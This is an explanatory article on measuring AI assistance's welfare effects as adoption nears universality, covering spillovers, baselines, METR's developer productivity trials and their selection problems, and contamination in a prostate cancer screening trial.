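# Measuring what AI assistance does for people when almost nobody is left without it

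## What a comparison with people without AI measures

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person with some independence, such as booking travel, writing software, filling in tax forms or applying for jobs. Judging the quality of this work is easier than finding out how much better off users are for having the agent. That requires comparing a user's income, health and satisfaction with life to what they would have been at the same moment without the agent, which nobody observes.

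Suppose an employer or a health insurer pays the developer of an AI agent in proportion to how much the agent improves its users' welfare. Someone must then estimate how those users would have fared without the agent. This estimate is the baseline, and the developer is paid for any improvement over it. If the baseline is too low, the developer is paid for gains that would have happened anyway, and if it is too high, the developer goes unpaid for real help.

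A user's own past is a poor baseline because wages, prices and health change for reasons unrelated to AI. People who have chosen not to use AI are also a poor baseline because they differ from users in occupation, age, schooling and much else. A software developer with an AI agent would earn more than a cleaner without one even if the agent had no effect.

Random assignment removes such differences. An experimenter lets chance decide which people receive the treatment (here, AI assistance) and which go without. Because chance is unrelated to schooling or ambition, the two groups are alike on average in those respects, and also in respects that no one thought to measure. If their average outcomes later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the treatment. The group that goes without is called the holdout, and its outcomes show what happens without the treatment.

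A comparison with people without AI works only if treating one person leaves everyone else's outcomes unchanged. This assumption is safe enough for headache tablets. When some people's treatment does affect the outcomes of others, the effect is called a spillover, or interference in statistics. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, trace the formal no-interference assumption to the statistician David Cox in 1958 and to Donald Rubin, who later built it into his framework for causal inference. They add that the assumption is often unrealistic where people interact through markets, neighbourhoods or social ties.

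One example comes from Buenos Aires, where police guarded certain city blocks after the 1994 terrorist attack on a Jewish centre. If the guards drove car thieves to unguarded blocks, theft rose there, and comparing guarded with unguarded blocks overstates the guards' effect. If the patrols frightened thieves away from the surrounding streets as well, the same comparison understates their effect.

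### The individual baseline and the society-wide baseline

Let Y(d,p) be a person's average outcome, where d is the person's own use of AI (1 with it, 0 without) and p is the share of people who use AI. In a society where 90% of people use AI, Y(1,0.9) is the outcome of a user and Y(0,0.9) is the outcome of a non-user. Y(0,0) is the outcome of a person in a society where nobody uses AI.

"Without AI" can therefore mean two different things. The individual baseline, Y(0,p), is how one person would fare without AI while everyone else keeps it. The society-wide baseline, Y(0,0), is how people would fare if nobody had it. The two fit together as follows:

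Y(1,p) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,p) − Y(0,p)] + [Y(0,p) − Y(0,0)]

The left side is the total effect, the difference between being a user now and living in a society without AI. The first bracket is the individual effect, and the second is the spillover on non-users. The equation is trivial algebra, since it only adds and subtracts Y(0,p), but it helps show which effects an experiment can measure. An experimenter who runs a holdout in a society with widespread AI observes Y(1,p) in the treated group and Y(0,p) in the holdout, which gives the individual effect. They don't observe Y(0,0), so they can't measure the spillover or the total effect.

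If there are no spillovers, Y(0,p) equals Y(0,0), so the second bracket is zero and the individual effect is the whole effect. Otherwise, the comparison leaves out the second bracket. Celli and colleagues cite a similar result by Mealli and Viviens for a common design that compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups. Under interference, that design gives the total effect on the treated minus the spillover on the controls, and does not give either one separately.

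Using a single number p is a simplification. Celli and colleagues use a weighted measure of exposure, so that the treatment of a close neighbour can count more than the treatment of a stranger. For AI, the people whose treatment matters most may be rivals for the same job, who may live far away.

### Job applicants with and without AI

A hypothetical labour market has jobs for exactly half of all applicants. Some applicants use AI to find openings and write their cover letters, and they are 1.5 times as likely as non-users to get a job. AI does not create any jobs in this market or improve the match between people and jobs.

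If a non-user's chance is n, a user's is 1.5n. The average chance across everybody must be one half, so p × 1.5n + (1 − p) × n = 0.5, which gives n = 0.5 / (1 + 0.5p). At p = 0.9, the non-user's chance is 0.5 / 1.45, or 34.5%, and the user's is 51.7%. The table gives the results for other shares of users, with chances in per cent and effects in percentage points.

| Share using AI, p | User's chance, Y(1,p) | Non-user's chance, Y(0,p) | Individual effect | Spillover on non-users | Total effect on users |
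|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.1 | 71.4 | 47.6 | 23.8 | −2.4 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | −10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 51.7 | 34.5 | 17.2 | −15.5 | 1.7 |
| close to 1 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | −16.7 | 0.0 |

When 90% of applicants use AI, a holdout shows that using it raises an applicant's chance of finding work by 17 percentage points. Yet the average applicant gains nothing, because half of all applicants find work no matter how many use AI. Most of the 17-point difference arises because a non-user's chance fell from 50% when nobody used AI to 34.5%.

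If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs and 900 of them use AI, the users get about 466 of the jobs and the 100 non-users get about 34. If nobody had AI, the same two groups would get 450 and 50. AI has therefore moved about 16 jobs from non-users to users. A contract that paid the developer for the 17.2-percentage-point gap between the groups' success rates, for each of the 900 users, would pay for about 155 jobs.

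The 17-point difference is still correct for an individual. A job-seeker who gave up AI in this market would see her chance drop from about 52% to about 34%, which is a good reason for her to keep it and even to pay for it. The individual baseline is right for her decision because she cannot choose what everybody else does. A government deciding whether to subsidise such agents for everyone needs the society-wide baseline. Celli and colleagues define a quantity for this purpose, the average outcome of the whole population under the actual policy minus its average outcome if nobody were treated, and regard it as arguably the most relevant one for policy. In the job market above, this difference is zero at every level of adoption.

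The effect on society as a whole can also be negative. If each user pays a subscription and adoption approaches 100%, users have the same 50% chance of a job as before AI arrived, but are poorer by the price of the subscription. Anyone who cancels drops to a 33% chance. If the subscription costs less than those 17 points are worth, a comparison with a holdout group would show a benefit to users, even though they are all worse off than they would be in a society without the product. Sobel showed in 2006, as Celli and colleagues recount, that researchers who ignore spillovers can judge an intervention beneficial when it harms both the treated and the untreated.

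Celli and colleagues divide the total effect differently, into the effect of a person's own treatment when no one else has it and the further effect of other people's treatment on those who are treated. With the numbers above, the first is a gain of 25 points and the second is a loss of 23.3, which leaves the same 1.7. An experiment's result also depends on when it is run. A trial in the first weeks of a new product, when few rivals have it, measures the 25 points, while a holdout at 90% adoption measures 17.2. Even if both experiments were faultless, neither would measure how an applicant compares with her counterpart in a world without AI.

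Spillovers can also be favourable. Suppose that 10% of people lose money to online fraud in a year when nobody has an agent to screen messages. Once 90% of people have one, fraud is less profitable and criminals attempt less of it, so only 4% of non-users and 2% of users lose money. Comparing users with the holdout gives a benefit of 2 percentage points. But users are 8 points safer than they would be in a society without such agents, and non-users are 6 points safer. A developer paid according to the holdout comparison would be paid for only a quarter of the benefit to users.

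A larger holdout does not help with any of this. In the job market at 90% adoption, comparing 2,000 people without AI with a very large group of users gives an estimated gain within about 2 points of the true 17 in 95 experiments out of 100. With 20,000 people without AI, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points. Both holdouts are large enough statistically, even though they are tiny in a country of many millions. Adding people only makes the estimate of the difference between Y(1,p) and Y(0,p) more precise, when the question may have been about Y(0,0). Even an experimenter who somehow took AI away from half of all applicants would find a gap of 20 points.

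### How many people use AI in late 2026

The current gap between the individual and society-wide baselines depends partly on p, the share of people who use AI, which is still well below 1. The best-documented US figure comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which found that 62% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026. It also found that 45% of workers used it for their jobs and 55% of adults used it outside work.

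Their source is the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 people per round. Respondents read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then say whether they use it for their job and whether they use it outside their job. The commercial panel that supplies the respondents is not a random sample of the population, so the researchers select and weight respondents to match official statistics on age, education, income and other traits. They report that the results also agree with government surveys on measures they did not adjust for, such as hours worked and earnings.

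*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a quarterly series from the same survey, shows use rising every quarter from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. For the next round, in August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts overall use at 60.8% and use at work at 40.5%. One round is too little to tell a pause from noise, but the drop is relevant to any forecast that assumes a smooth climb to 100%.

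Other polls give different numbers, partly because they ask different questions. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers told Gallup that they used AI in their jobs, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), compared with the 45% that Bick and colleagues found in May. Edison Research at SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports that 65% of adults use AI weekly, up from 52% in February. Writing on behalf of a technology industry association, Wham reports in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (2026) that, in November, 75% of adults had used generative AI at some time and 30% used it every day. The 75% includes both people who once asked a chatbot for a recipe and people who work with one all day, though taking AI away would hardly affect the first group.

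Surveys also miss AI that people do not notice. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound because respondents may not think of automatic writing suggestions in other software as generative AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much surveys can miss. In February 2026, 49% of US adults said that they used chatbots, but 60% said that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. At least 11% of adults must therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Only 30% said that they did not read the summaries, so at most 30% of adults clearly do neither.

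National averages also hide large differences between occupations. Over the four survey rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 81% of computer programmers and 80% of public relations specialists used generative AI at work, compared with 14% of janitors and 5% of animal caretakers. If spillovers come from competition for jobs and clients, a programmer is affected by the share of programmers who use AI, which is already close to the 0.9 in the example. Still, plenty of work is done without AI. No task in the survey had an adoption rate above 70%, and Harvard University reports that workers spend 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI.

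### How an untreated group disappears

As AI adoption rises, a study can lose its untreated group in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Members of the control group may get the treatment, or a close substitute, on their own, which is called contamination. Suppose that 40% of the holdout in the job market at 90% adoption use AI anyway and benefit as much as everyone else. The measured gap then falls from 17 points to about 10, although AI is as useful to each user as before. Researchers who know how many people in each group used AI can correct for this under fairly standard assumptions. They often won't know, because someone who gives up ChatGPT for a study still reads AI search summaries and accepts a word processor's suggestions. Pollsters face a milder version of this problem. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage (March 2026)* (2026), respondents who named a product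 bundled into other services, such as Gemini or Copilot, also had to say how they had reached it.

Spillovers distort the comparison even when everyone in the holdout group avoids AI and stays in the study to the end. Other people's AI use changes the group's prospects, so researchers observe Y(0,p) instead of Y(0,0). Stricter enforcement doesn't fix this. Researchers can sometimes make progress by varying the saturation, which is the share of people treated in each town, market or other cluster, and comparing untreated people across clusters. This works only if spillovers don't cross cluster boundaries.

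A treatment often affects the untreated comparison group too. Celli and colleagues describe a city that improves public transport in one district. Households move, demand for housing shifts, and rents change in every district, including those without a new line. This is a general-equilibrium effect, a spillover that reaches everyone through prices, wages, competition or changed institutions. With no unaffected district left, comparing treated with untreated districts can at best recover the effect of a district's own treatment at a given level of exposure, which corresponds to the individual effect above. Researchers could still use other cities that had built nothing as a comparison, but they can't do this for a technology that spreads through all cities at about the same time.

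Some outcomes are shared by a whole society, such as its general price level, an election result or the laws on what an agent may sign on a person's behalf. If AI changes one of these, it changes it for users and non-users alike, so an experiment comparing the two groups will show no difference in that outcome, however large the change. Since adjusting the comparison can't recover the effect, the remaining options are to look at another society, or to project the country's own past forward and measure how far events have departed from the projection. The projection can work for total effects over short periods if the past was regular enough.

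People may also refuse to go without AI. Some will not enrol in a study that might assign them to the holdout. Others enrol but drop out if they are assigned to it. This attrition biases the result if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other. When people refuse to enrol, the result is still correct for the volunteers, because they are assigned at random, but the volunteers are probably the people who expect to miss AI least. Suppose that AI is worth 30 points on some measure of welfare to half the population and 4 points to the other half, so the true average is 17. If only the second half agree to take part, even a flawless experiment will produce an estimate of 4, which leaves out the people who depend on AI most. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem when it recruited software developers for experiments on AI assistance.

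## METR's developer experiments: participants who will not work without AI

METR ran its first trial of AI assistance between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

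On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On AI-disallowed tasks they could not use generative AI, though they could still use search engines, some of which rely on it. They recorded their screens, which let METR check that they followed the rules. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The holdout in this design is a set of tasks instead of a group of people. Each developer does some tasks with AI allowed and some with it disallowed, so differences in skill between developers matter much less, and 246 tasks provide more statistical information than 16 people would. Each developer's times on the AI-disallowed tasks are that developer's baseline.

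Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. One participant, Domenic, maintains jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser. Domenic did 19 of the tasks, nine of them with AI. The AI kept breaking the project's conventions and needed constant correction, but Domenic found some repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, which may be why they felt faster.

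The models in this trial are long out of date, so the 19% result can't be used to estimate the effect of AI in late 2026. The trial is still relevant because participants' beliefs about their own work differed from METR's measurements by about 40 percentage points, and several of the substitutes for a holdout depend on such beliefs.

### What a "speedup of -18%" means

METR measures the change in completion time, S:

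S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means that AI saves time. At −50%, tasks take half as long with AI, and at +100% they take twice as long. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" means that tasks took 18% less time with AI, though the minus sign makes it look like a slowdown. Domenic writes the first trial's slowdown with a minus sign, giving its confidence interval as −40% to −2%, where METR gives +2% to +39%.

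S also differs from the change in output per hour. Someone who needs 18% less time per task finishes 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 times as many tasks in an hour, a rise of 22%. The difference is small here, but cutting time by 90% multiplies output by ten.

### The second study

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the result. The study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR paid all participants $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

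| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI (negative = time saved) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second study include zero, so the data are compatible with a large saving, no saving or a small loss. The new developers' estimated saving is smaller, even though they worked on a wider range of projects, including some small, young ones where AI would be expected to help more. With intervals this wide, the difference may be due to chance. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Such posts take the figure for ten people, omit its interval and treat time saved as extra output.

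The larger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. According to METR (2026), a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the least likely to join.

Developers who joined the study could still withhold tasks from random assignment. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

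Suppose that a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 5% on 60% of them and by 60% on the other 40%. The average saving is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%. If the developer withholds all the tasks where AI saves 60%, the study will measure a saving of 5%. That estimate is correct for the tasks submitted, so nothing in the data looks wrong. The real bias is probably smaller than in this example, because METR's 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks, and METR thinks that only a minority of tasks went missing.

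Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of the AI-disallowed tasks. This attrition is a worse problem than withholding tasks because it can make the estimate wrong even for the tasks submitted. Suppose each group has five short tasks that take 2 hours without AI and five long tasks that take 10, and AI halves both times. The averages should be 3 hours with AI and 6 without. If developers abandon four of the five long tasks in the AI-disallowed group, the average there falls to 3.3 hours, and a true saving of 50% appears as 10%. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts of difficulty, as METR did in the first trial, corrects for this only as far as the forecasts are accurate.

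### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. That inference is reasonable with respect to selection if developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, but the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can.

An outside reanalysis of the second study's public data provides a rough check. The estimated time saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. AI did save more where developers expected it to, but the difference was modest. If AI saved 12% instead of 60% on the withheld tasks in the example above, the true average would be about 8%, and the bias would hardly matter.

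The same reanalysis also includes a less favourable scenario, in which half of all tasks and developers are missing and resemble the cases where AI helped most. The estimate then rises to 20%. The reanalysis gives no margin of error for this figure, which is extrapolated from tasks that developers were willing to submit. Those tasks may include nothing comparable to one that AI shortens from twenty hours to two.

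Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes the refusals were mainly due to higher expectations of AI, but it cut the pay at the same time and cannot cleanly separate the two causes. People who turn down $50 an hour may have better-paid work. They may not be the people AI helps most, so their absence could bias the estimate in either direction.

Timing errors could also bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and works on something else for the 45 minutes in between. Recording 15 minutes gives a saving of 62.5%, while recording the full hour gives a slowdown of 50%. Developers told METR that such time was hard to report, and a few said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. Selection is therefore the only reason to treat the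 estimate as a lower bound, and the other errors could weaken that argument. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### What people would have done without AI

Even with a complete list of a developer's tasks, the baseline would be a problem, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each of which takes an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

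The old tasks would take the engineer 6 hours with AI instead of 8, a speed gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6 = 1.33). The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 50%. The gain in the value of the work is between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

The gaps between the three figures grow as AI improves. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the gain is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time well, but the developers in METR's first trial evidently did not know how much it helped.

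A developer who withholds a twenty-hour job from the experiment for fear of having to do it by hand would probably not do it without AI, and would spend the time on something else. Losing AI would therefore set that developer back by less than the eighteen hours it would save on the job. METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it easier a "Cadillac task". In a contract that pays an agent's developer for users' welfare, the baseline is what the user would have chosen to do without the agent. Measuring the time saved on whatever the user now does would overstate the improvement.

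### METR's alternative designs

METR listed six other approaches in February 2026 and has since tried several of them. The simplest is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay more. This should reduce all the forms of selection, since people are more willing to work without AI when the study is brief and well paid. Other researchers have paid ChatGPT users to stop using it for two weeks. But a brief study gives people little time to reorganise their work, and the cost rises as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a job that takes two hours with AI and twenty without costs METR $100 in the AI group and $1,000 in the other.

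METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, because their assignment would not depend on which ones they submit. But more of them would refuse to join, since half the participants would have to give up AI entirely. The study would also need many more people, because it would compare developers instead of hundreds of tasks.

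METR also gives AI agents tasks to do alone and records which ones they complete. These evaluations have no human participants who could refuse to work without AI. The results are relevant to productivity, but they don't measure how much a person gains from using AI. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its shorter research, includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests. As of mid-November 2026, the list includes no new trial comparing developers with and without AI.

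Researchers can also use observational data, which don't require anyone to work without AI, but they must then estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a coding agent, and had a language model estimate the time an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The work appeared to go 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. Selection would inflate this estimate because the transcripts contain only tasks for which people chose AI. It would have the opposite effect in the trial, which lacked tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. The researcher treats the result as a soft upper bound and thinks the true figure is substantially lower. Epoch AI, which studied the output of 41 software contributors, also acknowledges that it has no comparison with engineers working without AI.

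Observational studies can find real comparison groups while adoption is still uneven. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the paper found that agents raised lines of code by 30%, with no statistically significant increase in software releases. Submitted changes also took 49% longer to enter the code base because human review became a bottleneck. METR's trials left out this effect on colleagues because they counted only the developer's own hours. Now that 95% of the sampled firms have adopted coding agents, few are left to serve as a comparison for the next generation of tools.

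When no comparison group is available, researchers can ask people to estimate how they would work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Nobody had to give up AI to take part, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

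Surveys may better indicate how hard it would be to recruit a holdout. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI for a month, although METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the benefit. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher said they would trade 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If these answers are even roughly honest, paying participants $50 an hour will not secure many months of work without AI.

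Two further estimates use a company's own past as the baseline. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this increase implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if code quality did not change. Others at METR dispute this conclusion.

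METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these quick polls very little weight and warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

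The remaining design gives everyone the same task, so participants cannot withhold tasks. METR had proposed comparing people working with and without AI in this way, but its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had AI. Participants were randomly assigned to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours to make a program that trains AI models run faster. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

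Recruitment is easier because nobody has to work without AI, but the baseline is now an older AI model. The result shows what the newer model adds on one task. Converting it into a gain over no AI would require a separate comparison of Opus 4.6 with unaided work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that an assigned task also does not show whether people get more done in their ordinary jobs. It found that higher-scoring models brought no such increase, which is a reason not to apply the 1.8 to a whole working day.

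## Prostate screening and AI trials: control groups that get the treatment elsewhere

Some developers refused to join METR's experiments because they might have had to work without AI. In other trials, people in the control group stay to the end but get the treatment somewhere else, as happened in an American trial of prostate cancer screening that followed more than 76,000 men for over a decade.

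The screening test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a substance in the blood linked to prostate cancer and to some benign conditions. A high reading can lead to a biopsy and earlier treatment. The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial (PLCO) was meant to find out whether such screening prevents deaths. Between 1993 and 2001, ten US centres enrolled 76,685 men aged 55 to 74. The trial randomly assigned half of them to a PSA test every year for six years, with a rectal examination in four of those years. The other half received usual care, whatever they and their doctors would have chosen anyway.

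After 13 years, 158 men in the screened group and 145 in the control group had died of prostate cancer, as Andriole, Crawford and colleagues (2012) report in *Prostate Cancer Screening in the Randomized Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian Cancer*. The death rate in the screened group was 1.09 times that in the control group (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.36), so the data were compatible with anything from a 13% lower death rate to a 36% higher one. The most recent follow-up, at about 17 years, still shows no clear reduction, with a ratio of 0.93 (0.81 to 1.08), according to the review *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*.

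### How much screening the control group had

PSA testing was already common in the United States when the trial began, and 45% of the participants had been tested at least once in the three years before joining. The investigators knew that testing would continue in the control group, and they estimated that 52% of the controls had a test during the last screening round. Andriole and colleagues therefore describe their result as a comparison of organised with opportunistic screening.

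Shoag, Mittal and Hu (2016), in *Reevaluating PSA Testing Rates in the PLCO Trial*, re-examined the participants' health questionnaires and found that more than 80% of the controls had taken a PSA test within the previous three years. Counting any test during the trial brings the figure to around 90%, according to Medical Xpress' *NEJM letter calls prostate cancer screening guidelines into question* (2016). A man tested every second year appears in only half of the one-year figures, which helps explain how 52% and 90% can both describe the same group. Shoag said the trial had "compared men who were screened to other men who were screened".

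The National Cancer Institute's *Contamination Survey* explains that men in the screened group were told to leave out the tests they had as part of the trial, so their answers cannot be compared with the controls' answers to see which group had more testing. Some later accounts make that comparison, including *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer*, which remarks that the controls reported more testing than the screened group did.

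PLCO compared men who had more screening tests with men who had fewer. Pinsky, Blacka and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing contamination and compliance in the prostate component*, estimated an average of 5.0 tests per man in the screened group and 2.7 in the control group. The control figure comes from a survey of 2,427 of that group's 38,350 men. They reported only their most recent test, and a probability model converted their answers into numbers of tests.

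### How contamination dilutes an effect

Let E be the average effect of using a treatment and B the average outcome if nobody in the study used it. If a share u₁ of the treated group and a share u₀ of the control group use the treatment, then:

treated group's average = B + u₁E

control group's average = B + u₀E

measured difference = (u₁ − u₀) × E

The measured difference between the groups is the true effect, E, multiplied by the gap in their use of the treatment. Dividing the difference by the gap recovers E, provided that assignment affects people only by changing whether they use the treatment, and that the controls' version works as well as the trial's. For AI, E is only the effect of a person's own use, so this calculation does not recover the spillover from other people's use.

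In PLCO, if each test contributes equally, the controls received 2.7 ÷ 5.0 = 54% of the benefit of full screening, so the gap is 46%. If full screening prevents a quarter of prostate cancer deaths, the screened group's death rate is 75% of the rate without screening and the controls' rate is 86.5%, so the trial should find about 13% fewer deaths in the screened group. That reduction is at the edge of the 13-year confidence interval and well inside the 17-year one.

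With 145 deaths among the controls, a 13% reduction means about 19 fewer deaths in the screened group. By a standard approximation, a trial of this size would have only about a 20% chance of detecting that difference. If none of the controls had been screened, they would have had about 168 deaths, and the chance of detecting the same benefit would have been about 70%.

The size of the gap depends on how use is measured, and the PLCO data give at least three figures. The gap is 46% if we count tests, and about 10% if we count men who had any test, assuming everyone in the screened group had at least one. Counting diagnoses gives 36%. Pinsky and colleagues report 2,538 cancers in the screened group and 1,984 in the control group during the screening years, when about 950 would have been expected in each group without screening. The controls therefore had 64% as many extra diagnoses as the screened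 men. Dividing the trial's measured effect by 0.10 instead of 0.46 makes the estimated benefit more than four times as large. The choice between them depends on whether most of the benefit comes from a man's first test, which cannot be determined from the trial.

The difference in treatment between trial groups also shrinks when people assigned to the treatment don't get it. In CAP, a large British trial of PSA screening, 60% of the men assigned to screening were not screened and 10–15% of the controls were, according to *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer*. The share of men screened therefore differed by only 25 to 30 percentage points between the groups.

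### What happens as the gap approaches zero

Rescaling corrects the average estimate but magnifies the random error by the same factor. In the table below, the true effect is 10 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. The last column gives the number of participants needed to make the rescaled estimate as precise as one from a trial with no contamination.

| Gap in use (percentage points) | Expected measured difference | Rescaled estimate | 95% range | Participants needed |
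|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 6 to 14 | 1× |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 2 to 18 | 4× |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | −10 to 30 | 25× |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | −29 to 49 | 100× |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | −68 to 88 | 400× |

A larger trial would narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't remove systematic errors, which rescaling magnifies too. Suppose 95% of the treated group and 85% of the controls use AI, but only 75% of the controls report using it. The gap in use then looks like 20 points instead of 10, which halves the estimated effect. Or suppose being chosen for the treatment makes people work slightly harder, which adds half a point to their results. With a 10-point gap in use, that half point adds 5 points to the rescaled estimate.

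As more of the control group uses AI, the estimate also describes fewer people. In the same trial, 85% of people use AI whichever group they are in, and 5% never use it (assuming that nobody uses AI only when told not to). These people are equally common in both groups, so they don't affect the measured difference. It comes entirely from the remaining 10%, who use AI only if they are given it. If they gain 5 points from AI and the 85% who always use it gain 20, the rescaled estimate is 5. METR lost the people who depended most on AI because they refused to take part. In a contaminated trial they do take part, but the estimate still leaves out their gains because they use AI in both groups.

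### Estimating the effect of screening against no screening

Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling the effects of screening on prostate cancer mortality*, tried to compare screening with no screening by combining data from PLCO and the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC). The European trial had found 21% fewer prostate cancer deaths in its screened group, and its controls had much less screening than PLCO's.

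The researchers gave each of the four groups a dose of screening, rather than classing it as screened or unscreened. The dose was the mean lead time, the average time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. If screening finds a cancer when a man is 64 that would otherwise have been found at 68, the lead time is four years. A group with no screening has a lead time of zero, so the researchers could extend the relationship between dose and deaths to such a group, even though neither trial had one.

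The researchers estimated lead times in four ways. One compared the diagnoses in each group with US rates from 1986, just before PSA screening began, and the other three used models of how prostate cancer develops. Both screened groups had lead times of about four years, and PLCO's controls had a much longer lead time than the European controls. Each additional year of lead time was associated with a 7–9% lower risk of dying from prostate cancer. At 8% a year, four years give a reduction of 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%. The published estimates of the reduction relative to no screening range from 25% to 32%, compared with 16% from pooling the two trials in the ordinary way.

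The main objection is that PLCO contributes little to this result. Over the 11 years analysed, 111 men in its screened group and 109 in its control group died of prostate cancer. The evidence of a benefit comes mostly from Europe, and it applies to PLCO only if a year of lead time prevents as many deaths in both places. The researchers found no sign of a difference between the trials (P = 0.37 to 0.47), but they accept that they may have lacked the statistical power to detect one.

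The trials also seem to have differed in treatment as well as in the amount of screening. Andriole and colleagues point out that in the European trial, screened men with cancer were more likely than controls to be treated at academic centres, and the two groups received different treatments for some high-risk cancers. In PLCO, treatment was similar in both groups. Part of the European benefit may therefore have come from better treatment.

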